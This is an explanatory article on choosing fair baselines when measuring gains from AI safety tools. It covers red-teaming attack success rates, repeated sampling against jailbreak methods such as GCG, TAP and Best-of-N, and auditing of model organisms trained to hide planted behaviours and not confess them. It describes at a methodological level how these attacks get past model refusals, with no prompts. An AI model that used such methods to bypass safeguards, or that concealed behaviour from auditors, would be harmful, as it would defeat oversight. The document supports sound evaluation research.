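# Fair Baselines for Measuring Gains from AI Safety Tools

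## What an uplift claim compares

Uplift is the difference in results between working with a tool and working without it, other things held equal. In AI safety, developers make uplift claims about tools that help people find, explain or judge failures in AI models. They typically claim that a tool finds more failures than its users would have found without it, or finds the same failures for less money. Developers can observe what someone achieves with the tool, but nobody can observe what the same person would have achieved without it. The size of the claimed gain depends equally on both results.

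### Three kinds of tool

Red-teaming tools search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, is a typical example. A researcher starts with a hypothesis about a model, and an automated agent tests the model in many multi-turn conversations with simulated users and software tools. Petri then scores and summarises the model's behaviour, so each hypothesis takes the researcher minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

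Interpretability tools read a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Gradient attribution, one of the simpler tools, calculates for each part of the input how much a slight change would shift the model's answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small language models that answer yes or no based on ten named fields, such as a risk estimate or whether logging is on. The tool gives each field a score, and a high score suggests that the answer depends on that field.

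Oversight tools help a reviewer judge a model's output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking assistant for people who rate whether a sentence written by the Gemini model is accurate. The assistant splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web and picks out quotations relevant to each claim. The experimenters could choose how much of the assistant's output to show raters, from search results alone to a verdict with a confidence score.

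Petri needs only black-box access to the model under test, meaning its inputs and outputs, while gradient attribution needs white-box access, which also includes the activations and weights. Anyone with white-box access can normally also ask the model questions, so a white-box tool has to add something to what questioning alone would give.

### How developers test a tool

A test needs a target model, a user, a budget, a judge and a score. The target is often a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's flaws, so nobody can tell how many a tool has missed. With a model organism, researchers know which flaw the tool should find, but the test is less realistic.

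In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to confess to it. The user in this test is an investigator agent, an AI model (here Claude Haiku 4.5) that examines another model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. The agent can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting tool output, it must make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The judge is another language model, which marks the run as a success if any guess captures the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every pairing of tool and target 16 times, and the score is the share of successful runs.

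The other two studies fill in the same five parts quite differently.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 56 models with a planted behaviour | 720 models with a planted decision rule | Sentences from Gemini's answers to users |
| User | An investigator agent | One language model that infers the rule and another that applies it | Paid online raters without special fact-checking skill |
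| Budget | 25,000 tokens, ten guesses | Ten examples of the target's decisions | In the main comparison, the first 42 sentences per rater |
| Judge | A language model | A check against the target's own decisions | A check against labels from high-quality raters |
| Score | Share of runs that identify the behaviour | Share of unseen decisions predicted correctly | Share of ratings that match the label |

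Red-teaming studies mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals (such as obtaining instructions for a phishing website) for which a method got a response that the judge counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, not goals. Suppose a team sends ten prompts for each of 100 goals, and 60 of the 1,000 prompts succeed, spread across 40 goals. If one success is enough to meet a goal, the attack success rate is 40%, although only 6% of the prompts worked.

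Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured failure rate depends on the procedure for drawing failures out, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and how the testers sample, as well as on the model itself. Changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. An uplift figure is the difference between two such rates, so it measures the tool's effect only if nothing but the tool changed between the two measurements.

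### The uplift formula

For a target *m*, a user *u* and a budget *b*:

uplift(*m*, *u*, *b*) = E[score with the tool | *m*, *u*, *b*] − E[score without the tool | *m*, *u*, *b*]

E is the expected value, the average over many repetitions, and the vertical bar means "given". The average is necessary because people and models both do better on some attempts than others.

In the test by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points. It had an auxiliary model write many varied text openings, which the target then continued as raw text. The worst tool, which altered the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, an uplift of minus 13.2 points. A tool can lower success because real users spend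 part of their budget on it and sometimes misread what it returns, whereas an ideal user would ignore any tool that didn't help.

The letters in brackets matter because the same tool can have a different uplift on a different target. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results of five white-box tools. The tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The tools therefore have no single uplift, and an average over both groups would depend on how many models of each type the researchers built.

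Other researchers use "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute has used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which deals with harmful capabilities, compares people who have AI assistance with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search. The subtraction is the same, but a large result there is bad news, whereas the developer of a safety tool hopes for one. The trial guidelines also contain the objection that "uplift" implies improvement. The formula does not imply it, and the honesty tool is a reason not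 to add that assumption.

### The control group

The second term of the formula is counterfactual, meaning that it describes something that did not happen. The International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) similarly defines a treatment effect by comparing the outcome with what would have happened to the same subjects under an alternative treatment, or none. No patient can both take a drug and not take it over the same period. Likewise, a reviewer who has checked a batch of sentences with an assistant can no longer check them for the first time without one.

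Researchers use a control group, which does the same task without the tool. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups are alike on average, and the control group's score estimates what the tool's users would have scored without it. Jain and colleagues split a pool of online raters among ten experiments so that no rater took part in more than one. On the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, an estimated uplift of 4 percentage points.

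A before-and-after comparison would have cost less but could have badly overstated the assistant's benefit. Jain and colleagues also measured unaided raters on their full set of 1,918 sentences in two waves. Accuracy rose from 75.1% in the early wave to 82.7% in the later one, which the researchers attribute to practice. If the later wave had used the assistant, a developer without a control group could have credited it with 7.6 points of improvement that it did not cause.

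AI users reduce the problem but do not remove it. A developer can start an investigator agent with no memory of earlier runs and give it the same target with and without the tool. Similarly, *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on a model trained for automated red teaming, compares the trained attacker with a frozen general-purpose model in the same software harness, so the harness cannot explain a difference. Runs still vary by chance, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues repeated theirs.

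In studies with human participants, the control group can also be compromised partway through. The trial guidelines warn that people in the control group may use an AI model without permission, and that providers may update a model during the study. Unauthorised use usually shrinks the measured gain, since part of the control group is in effect using the tool. Even without these problems, the baseline depends on what the control group does. It might send plain prompts, rely on an expert's usual methods, leave the work to an AI or use the best existing tool, and each choice gives a different baseline value.

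### Estimate and estimand

Statisticians call the quantity a study is trying to measure the estimand, the method of calculating a number from the data the estimator, and the resulting number the estimate. ICH asks trial planners to decide on the estimand first, then choose a design and an estimator to suit it.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why this matters with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% of those on standard care. If the researchers followed both groups for three years, the two figures may be comparable. But suppose they followed the treated patients for two years and the controls for three, so the controls had an extra year in which to die. Both figures may be accurate, but one estimates two-year survival and the other three-year survival, so the difference between them doesn't show which treatment is better. A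 larger sample would reduce the uncertainty in each figure but would not fix this mismatch.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that no competent medical team would make this mistake, but they find its equivalent in published red-teaming comparisons, where one method gets hundreds of tries per goal and the other gets one. Such comparisons violate a requirement they call conceptual coherence, which is that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. They also require measurement validity, which fails when, for instance, the judge makes more mistakes for one method than for the other.

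Even with equal follow-up, a reader can draw weaker or stronger conclusions from the trial. Saying that 65% exceeds 40% describes the patients in the study. Saying that the treatment would improve survival among patients in general is an inference, which needs a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on side effects and perhaps cost. Claims about safety tools shift from description to evaluation just as easily, often within a single sentence of an abstract.

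ICH's framework also covers how to handle participants who don't use the treatment as intended, which tool studies tend to leave open. When some patients stop taking their drug, the planners must decide in advance which effect they want to measure. They can count all patients as assigned, which measures the effect of prescribing the drug, or they can ask what would have happened had everyone continued. The same choice arises when an investigator agent has a tool but hardly uses it. Counting those runs measures the value of providing the tool, while estimating how the agent would have done with proper use measures something closer to the tool's potential but requires further assumptions.

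The trial guidelines include a sentence template that requires writers to state most of these choices, with slots for the population and task, the type of access, the size of the effect, the counterfactual and the study period. Adapted to the best result of Sheshadri and colleagues, it would read roughly: "On 56 models with planted behaviours, giving a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the text-completion tool raised its success rate by 22.5 points, compared with the same agent using chat alone within the same token limit." The claim "The tool improves auditing by 63%" is based on the same data but omits nearly all of these details.

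### Absolute and relative gains

The 63% in that sentence is the relative gain (58.0 divided by 35.5 is 1.63). The absolute gain, which the uplift formula gives, is 22.5 points. A developer can also correctly report a 35% reduction in failures, because the agent missed the behaviour in 64.5% of runs without the tool and 42.0% with it.

The choice can change which of two tools looks better. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for a trained attacker and an untrained baseline, on kinds of goal that appeared in training and on unfamiliar ones. The table lists these rates with the results above. The last column gives the change in the share of misses, meaning goals not met, behaviours not identified or sentences rated wrongly.

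| Comparison | Without | With | Absolute gain | Ratio | Change in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, familiar goals | 33.89% | 85% | +51.1 points | 2.51 | −77% |
| Trained attacker, unfamiliar goals | 20.87% | 29.35% | +8.5 points | 1.41 | −11% |
| Investigator agent, best tool | 35.5% | 58.0% | +22.5 points | 1.63 | −35% |
| Investigator agent, worst tool | 35.5% | 22.3% | −13.2 points | 0.63 | +20% |
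| Human raters, search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% | +4.0 points | 1.06 | −13% |

Measured as a ratio, the trained attacker's gain on unfamiliar goals (1.41) is much larger than the fact-checking assistant's (1.06), but the assistant removes a slightly larger share of misses. The order changes because the starting points differ. Raters who are already right 69.3% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.44, while a method that starts at 20.87% could improve almost fivefold.

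Relative figures mislead most when the outcome is rare. If a tool raises the share of prompts that expose a certain failure from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, its developer can truthfully say that it triples the discovery rate, but a user who sends 1,000 prompts will still most likely not find the failure. For this reason, medical reporting standards ask for both relative and absolute figures. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* cites a comparison of two stomach-acid drugs in which 18.3% of patients died in one group and 17.5% in the other, reported as a risk ratio of 1.05 and an absolute difference of 0.93 percentage points. Yet according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both.

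## Choosing the comparison condition

A developer who reports both figures can still make almost any tool look good by picking a weak enough baseline. Researchers who test counselling or exercise programmes also have to choose a comparator, since a sugar pill makes little sense as their control. An expert panel for the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the best comparator is the one that serves the main purpose of the trial (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). In the panel's experience, people who disagree about the comparator often disagree about what the trial is for. If a reviewer insists on a different comparator, the trial may no longer answer the researchers' question.

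### Six baselines

The table lists the main candidates for a safety tool, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Question it answers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | Does the tool find anything at all? | It credits the tool with failures that anyone would have found |
| One plain sample per prompt | Does the tool find failures that a quick check misses? | It mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of trying more often |
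| Plain sampling at equal budget | Does the tool beat spending the same money on more attempts? | It ignores what a skilled person would do with the money |
| Unaided expert | Should the tool replace manual work? | It overstates the gain if experts already use AI |
| Expert with a general-purpose AI agent | Is the tool worth buying for a team that has such an agent? | It can hide a method that works, if the agent gets the same results another way |
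| Best existing tool, properly tuned | Should the tool replace the one in use? | A tie does not show whether either tool is any good |

The order is only rough, because a thousand dollars of plain sampling may be better than an unaided expert at finding failures that occur at random, while the expert may be better at finding failures that take several planned steps to provoke.

A "no effort" baseline corresponds to the no-treatment groups and waiting lists in medical trials. Critics say these comparisons show only that a therapy is better than nothing. Comparing a tool with no effort is a reasonable first test for a prototype, but it is little help in deciding whether to buy the tool, because a team that doesn't buy it will still test its model somehow.

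A baseline of one plain sample per prompt can be nearly as weak, though it looks more demanding. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, where Llama 2 7B Chat had complied with 31% of them when asked once. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at a high temperature (a setting that makes responses more random), and for 83% of the prompts at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries. That is a gain of 5 percentage points over repeated sampling, which is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Measured against the single-sample baseline, the same attack would appear to gain 57 points.

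Comparing a tool with plain sampling at equal budget removes the advantage of extra tries, but it does not show why the tool wins. A tool meant to exploit a model's internal representations might succeed only because a strong language model writes its prompts. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers need a control that is identical except for the component thought to produce the gain. Zhong and colleagues did this in their interpretability test by giving every agent the same instructions and examples and changing only the tool's output. A stricter version gives the control group sham tool outputs.

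The help available to an "unaided" control group varies between studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI access changes human performance. Some of these studies limited their control groups to basic internet search, while others let them consult human experts or use alternative software. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before they had the AI assistant Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over autocomplete. The interviewees recommended describing the technology or workflow that the new tool displaces.

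For a team that already has a capable AI agent, the relevant comparison is with that agent working without the tool, and this often makes the tool look less useful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They tried three tools that read the model's activations, each chosen because it had helped in earlier tests on models with planted flaws. None of them beat the same agent reading only the transcript. The tools often picked up the relevant feature of the prompt, but the agent could usually see that feature in the transcript already. The researchers add that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

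A comparison with the best existing tool works best when it also includes a simpler baseline. If two tools score the same, both may be excellent or both may be useless, and a simple third condition can show which. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for experiments on algorithms, recommends including a simple, well-known baseline in every experiment along with the competitive alternatives. It notes that even random choice is often a relevant baseline and takes very few resources to run.

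### An invented example

In an invented example, a red-teaming tool finds 12 distinct failures in a model for $1,000. Sending each test prompt once finds 2. Plain sampling finds 9 for $1,000, and an expert using a general-purpose agent finds 11 for the same total, including the expert's time.

| Baseline | Failures found | Tool's result as a multiple | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plain samples | 2 | 6 | 10 |
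| $1,000 of plain sampling | 9 | 1.33 | 3 |
| $1,000 of an expert with an agent | 11 | 1.09 | 1 |

The developer could truthfully advertise any of the three multiples. The first is the most impressive, but single samples would cost far less than $1,000, so it partly measures the effect of spending more. The second is relevant to a team that has a budget for queries but nobody to direct them, and the third to a team that employs a red-teaming expert.

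A stronger baseline also makes the difference easier to explain by chance. If failures turn up independently of one another, the difference between 12 and 11 has a standard deviation of about 5, so a second run could easily put the expert ahead. A second run could easily reverse the order of 12 and 9 too, but the difference from single samples is hard to explain by chance.

The counts also don't show whether the tool and the expert found the same failures. If the expert missed 8 of the 12 failures the tool found, the two together would find 19, and a team might sensibly pay for both. But using both would cost $2,000, so the fair comparison would be with an expert who has $2,000 to spend.

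### What to hold equal

Whichever baseline researchers choose, the two conditions should differ only in the tool. Both must target the same version of the model and use the same list of goals. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after the team started designing its study. If a team tests the tool before such a change and the baseline after it, the increase in refusals will make the tool look more effective than it is.

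The control group should also have the same access to the model as the group using the tool. If the tool reads activations and the control group can only chat with the model, the result combines the value of the tool with the value of access. An auditor who already has the weights needs to know only the value of the tool, so the control group should have the weights and some simple way to use them. To control for screen design, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout but with the AI features switched off, because a clearer screen could help people by itself. It also advises logging how hard people work, since access to AI may motivate them to try harder.

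Researchers can rarely equalise money, time and queries at once. The tool in the invented example might use up its $1,000 in an hour, while the expert takes two days. A team that has to approve a model by tomorrow would prefer the tool even if it found slightly fewer failures. It makes sense to match the resource that users run out of first and report the others.

The stopping rule, which determines when each side must finish, can bias a comparison without anyone noticing. If the tool runs until it finds a failure but the control group must stop after an hour, the tool will succeed more often even if it is no better per hour. Allowing one side more guesses has a similar effect. In the *AuditBench* test, the agent made ten guesses with or without a tool. If it had made only one guess without a tool, some of the measured gain would have come from the nine extra guesses.

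Using the same judge for both conditions is necessary but may not be enough. Automated judges can mistake confused responses for compliance, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks that add meaningless characters to a prompt produce more of these responses. They recommend measuring the judge's error rate separately for each method.

### Unequal tuning

Developers usually spend weeks tuning their own tool and then run the baseline on its default settings. A well-documented case comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers of new optimizers have claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice.

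In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that several of these developers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That gain was as large as the gains claimed for most of the rival optimizers.

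Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by the same procedure, varying one setting at a time and repeating until nothing improved. None of the others was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The best optimizers were still faster than AdamW, so tuning the baseline reduced the measured gain but did not eliminate it.

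Giving every method identical settings would not have been fair either. One setting, weight decay, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Researchers need to equalise the effort spent on finding good settings instead. They also need to compare finished runs, because Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change during training. Even careful tuning does not produce a ranking that holds everywhere. Another team ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and ranked some optimizers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to the other team's smaller batches of training data.

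Plain sampling also has settings to tune. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per prompt at various temperatures. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at most temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature. A developer who leaves plain sampling at a low default temperature therefore makes the same mistake as the optimizer researchers.

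Weak baselines are common in other fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers reporting that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform. The paper also cites a team that re-examined seven papers on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. The team found no improvement, because the seven papers reported much lower scores for the original models than others had already published. Readers can check this themselves when someone else has published a result for the baseline.

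*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a baseline strong if researchers have tuned it with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. It also asks them to state the tuning budget, such as 30 trial runs per method, and to take final results from cases they did not use for tuning. A red-teaming study could likewise report how many prompt versions it tried for the new method and for the baseline, and on which models.

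### Should the control group get the tool's price?

In development aid, "cash benchmarking" means comparing a programme with giving its cost in cash to the people it serves. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, asks whether a programme run by the US aid agency USAID can do more for poor people with a dollar than they could do for themselves. The equivalent for a safety tool is to let the control group spend the licence fee on extra queries, more working hours or another AI agent.

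The argument for giving the control group the price of the tool in cash is that a buyer has to take that money from something else. If one group gets a $1,000 tool and the other gets nothing, part of the measured gain may come from having $1,000 more to spend. If the control group gets $1,000 instead, its purchases show what the buyer would be giving up.

Mulago Foundation's *Cash Benchmarking* calls the practice "a solution in search of a problem". It argues that most social programmes lack good evidence of any impact, and that nobody can compare a programme with cash before estimating its cost-effectiveness. Many safety tools are at the same stage. A research prototype often has no price, and any price assigned to it could soon be wrong. Money may also be hard to turn into useful work, since a team cannot always hire a second expert in the week before a release. An opinion article in Devex,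 a development news outlet, describes USAID's view that cost-effectiveness is one of several questions, and that the answers often support different conclusions.

These objections are good reasons not to match money when testing whether a prototype works. They are weaker once a developer tells people to buy the tool, because that advice assumes that the tool, at its price, is a better use of money than the alternatives. The control group should then get the same amount of money, in a form that the buyer could really spend. A study can serve both purposes by giving one group nothing extra, a second group the money and a third group the tool.

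### Today's practice or the best available?

Freedland and colleagues distinguish usual care, which is the care patients happen to receive, from the standard of care, which follows current guidelines. They use the term "optimized care" when researchers bring the control group's treatment up to standard because clinics do not follow the guidelines. Red-teaming has no agreed guidelines of this kind, but what red teams do also differs from what they could do.

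The argument for using current practice as the baseline is that it predicts what will change when a team adopts the tool. If the team in the invented example currently sends each prompt once, it will go from finding 2 failures to finding 12. A best practice has no benefit if teams don't follow it. The panel also rejects the idea that a trial is more rigorous just because its comparator is harder to beat. A stronger comparator can make a trial much more expensive, since detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many participants.

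But usual practice varies so much that a result from one team may not apply to the next, and a developer can choose a team with poor habits. More seriously, the team could improve its practice without buying anything new. For the same $1,000, an expert with an agent would have found 9 extra failures to the tool's 10, though not necessarily the same ones. A developer who compares the tool only with the team's current practice credits the tool with all 10.

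The best available practice is therefore the better default baseline for claims about a tool's merit, provided that it is available to the intended user. A team without an expert should instead use $1,000 of well-tuned plain sampling as the baseline. Today's practice is still the right baseline for forecasting what will happen in a particular organisation. A developer who knows the gain over each baseline should publish both.

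### Why baselines go out of date

An uplift figure can become wrong even if the tool works as well as before. Suppose that next year's general-purpose agent lets the expert in the invented example find 14 failures for $1,000. The tool still finds 12, but its result falls from 1.09 times the baseline to 0.86 times. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, its developer may be able to install a newer one, so a fair new comparison would upgrade both the tool and the baseline.

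General-purpose models also make strong baselines cheaper to build. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, collected 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had proposed a new deep learning method. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task. Its program could run for at most 30 minutes, on ordinary processors and without pretrained models. They scored the result as

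baseline strength = (new baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

where each term is a score on the task and the trivial predictor might always guess the most common answer. A strength of 0 means no better than trivial, and 1 means as good as the published method. The median was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method.

The result is harder to interpret because, for most tasks, the model could read the published score in the documentation, which gave it a target to beat. More than half of the successful programs also used gradient-boosted trees, a technique much older than the studies, so many of the original researchers could have built similar baselines. A reviewer can now get one with half an hour of computing, so developers have less excuse for omitting it.

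Some researchers restrict the baseline to older resources. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, a control group may have access only to "2023 level online resources". The aim is to keep AI out of the control condition, which is difficult now that search engines include AI. Such a baseline makes sense for measuring how much AI in general has added to a risk, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to buy a safety tool in late 2026, because their alternative is working with current models.

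Always updating the baseline, however, can hide a large gain that builds up over many releases, a problem that one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared to boiling a frog. If each release is 1.1 times as good as the one before, each comparison shows only a small gain, but performance nearly doubles after seven releases. A developer can avoid this by also keeping one fixed baseline. Rerunning both baselines takes little more than computing time when the users are AIs, but it requires recruiting new participants when they are human, so published results from human studies are likely to stay in use long after their baselines are outdated.

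## Red-teaming tools against repeated plain sampling

A language model usually gives a different response each time it receives the same prompt, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later try. A red-teaming tool that makes many tries per goal benefits from this randomness as well as from whatever its technique adds. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how often simply repeating the original request would have succeeded.

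### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a prompt produces a failure with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. One try comes to nothing with probability 1 − *p*, two tries with probability (1 − *p*)², and *K* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in *K* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, this chance is 1% for one try, 39% for 50 tries, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. The prompt and the model are the same throughout.

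A study reports an average over many prompts, and *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, differs between prompts. The average success rate within *K* tries depends on the spread of *p* as well as its mean. In all three invented settings below, the mean of *p* is 20%.

| How *p* is spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has *p* = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
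| Half have *p* = 0.39, half have *p* = 0.01 | 20% | 54% | 70% | 99% |
| A fifth always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For a given average single-try success rate, plain sampling succeeds on the most prompts within *K* tries when every prompt has the same rate. When rates vary, more tries are wasted on prompts that have already succeeded. A developer who knows only the average rate therefore cannot work out what plain sampling would achieve at the tool's budget.

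Real prompts vary a great deal in *p*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests shrank much more slowly on most models, because a few requests with a tiny *p* kept failing after many tries. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the budget, so none were left to slow the average down.

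*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts success at large budgets from the spread in *p*. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the values of *p*. For large *K*, the share of prompts without any success then falls in proportion to *K*^−α, where α is one of the two fitted parameters. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the prompts that had no success will still have none after ten times as many tries.

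Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per prompt to predict success at 1,000 tries, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Putting each prompt's observed success rate directly into the formula gave a mean error of 12.04 points. That shortcut treats a prompt with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed, so it underestimates how well repeated sampling works.

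### Three comparisons re-examined

The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Generation Exploitation's developers reported an attack success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their method and 31% for an older one, GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. For their own method, they drew eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 sampling settings and used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392. GCG ran for 500 steps but got only one response per prompt at the end. Under these rules, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time with Generation Exploitation and 1% of the time with GCG.

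Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two estimands differ. For a closer match, they suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts worked. They do not claim that GCG is the better method.

Another experiment tested whether particular sampling settings make a model more vulnerable, as the original study had argued. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the best of 49 responses did much better at high ones. The spread of *p* across prompts explains the difference. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost no chance gained a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out for a single response, but over 49 responses the small chances added up. The pattern was less clear on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where single-response success also rose noticeably with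 temperature.

Their third case is the rerun described earlier, in which 50 plain resamples per prompt reached 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 88% for the best of 17 published attacks. Plain resampling would have beaten most of the other attacks, which stayed below 60% on this model.

The two figures are not directly comparable because they came from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. The original study's 88% also had a margin of 4 points either way. The true gap could therefore be larger than 5 points, or plain sampling could be ahead. The prompts were also a lenient test, since many did not ask for anything clearly harmful. For these reasons, the rerun does not establish whether the best attack beats plain sampling.

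The phrase "best of several attempts" has two meanings in this literature. Some researchers count a goal as met if any of several prompt templates works on it, while others report the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each work on a different half of the goals, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Early stopping

Automated attacks often stop as soon as a judge reports a success. *K* is then a maximum, and the average number of tries is lower. For independent tries it is

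average tries used = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*) / *p*

Suppose a tool only resends the same prompt until it succeeds or reaches 392 tries, and each try succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01. The tool will use 98 tries on average and succeed 98% of the time. If a developer uses that average as the maximum for plain sampling, plain sampling will succeed only 63% of the time, even though the tool does nothing different. A fair comparison gives both the same maximum and the same stopping rule.

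The average is also misleading if it covers only successful runs, because a method uses its full budget on the goals it fails to achieve. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting the full budget for every failed run.

Stopping a run early creates a further problem when one judge ends the run and another scores it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that stopping changes which responses the model generates. A lenient judge may end a run on a response that a stricter judge then rejects, with most of the tries unused. Plain sampling without early stopping would have continued and might have succeeded.

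### Success plotted against budget

Even when both methods get the same maximum number of tries, the result depends on what that maximum is. A fairer report plots the share of goals met against the number of tries for both methods, from one try up to the largest budget of interest, so readers can compare them at their own budget.

He and colleagues did this for 11 attack methods on 200 harmful requests, with up to 100 calls to the model under attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack method TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore have made either method look better.

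Best-of-N is a close relative of plain sampling. It makes small random changes to the prompt before each try and uses no second model to plan the attack. Averaged over five target models, it reached 81.3% at 100 calls and beat six of the seven methods in which a language model directs the attack. The seventh, ReNeLLM, reached 98.7% and needed only 3.9 calls on average. Results varied widely between targets, however. On GPT-4o, for example, Best-of-N reached 54.5% and TAP 85.0%. The model directing the attacks had only 7 billion parameters, so a red team with a stronger one might get better results from the same methods.

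Calls to the target are only part of an attack's budget. ReNeLLM made fewer of these calls by making many calls to its own attacking model, which He and colleagues count separately. They argue that calls to the target are the fairest common unit because every black-box attack needs them and companies limit them. A developer testing their own model faces no such limit and would care more about the total cost, which needs its own measure.

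The choice of unit matters even more for attacks that use a model's internals. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Beyer, Scholten and colleagues report that plain sampling of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 46% of requests with 50 responses and on 65% with 1,000, while an optimised attack reached 84% with 50. However, the attack first ran 250 optimisation steps, each taking about as much computation as 92 plain responses. With five steps it reached 64%, about the same as 1,000 plain responses, for roughly half the computation. The attack therefore beat plain sampling whether the budget was measured in responses or computation, but by much less when it was measured in computation.

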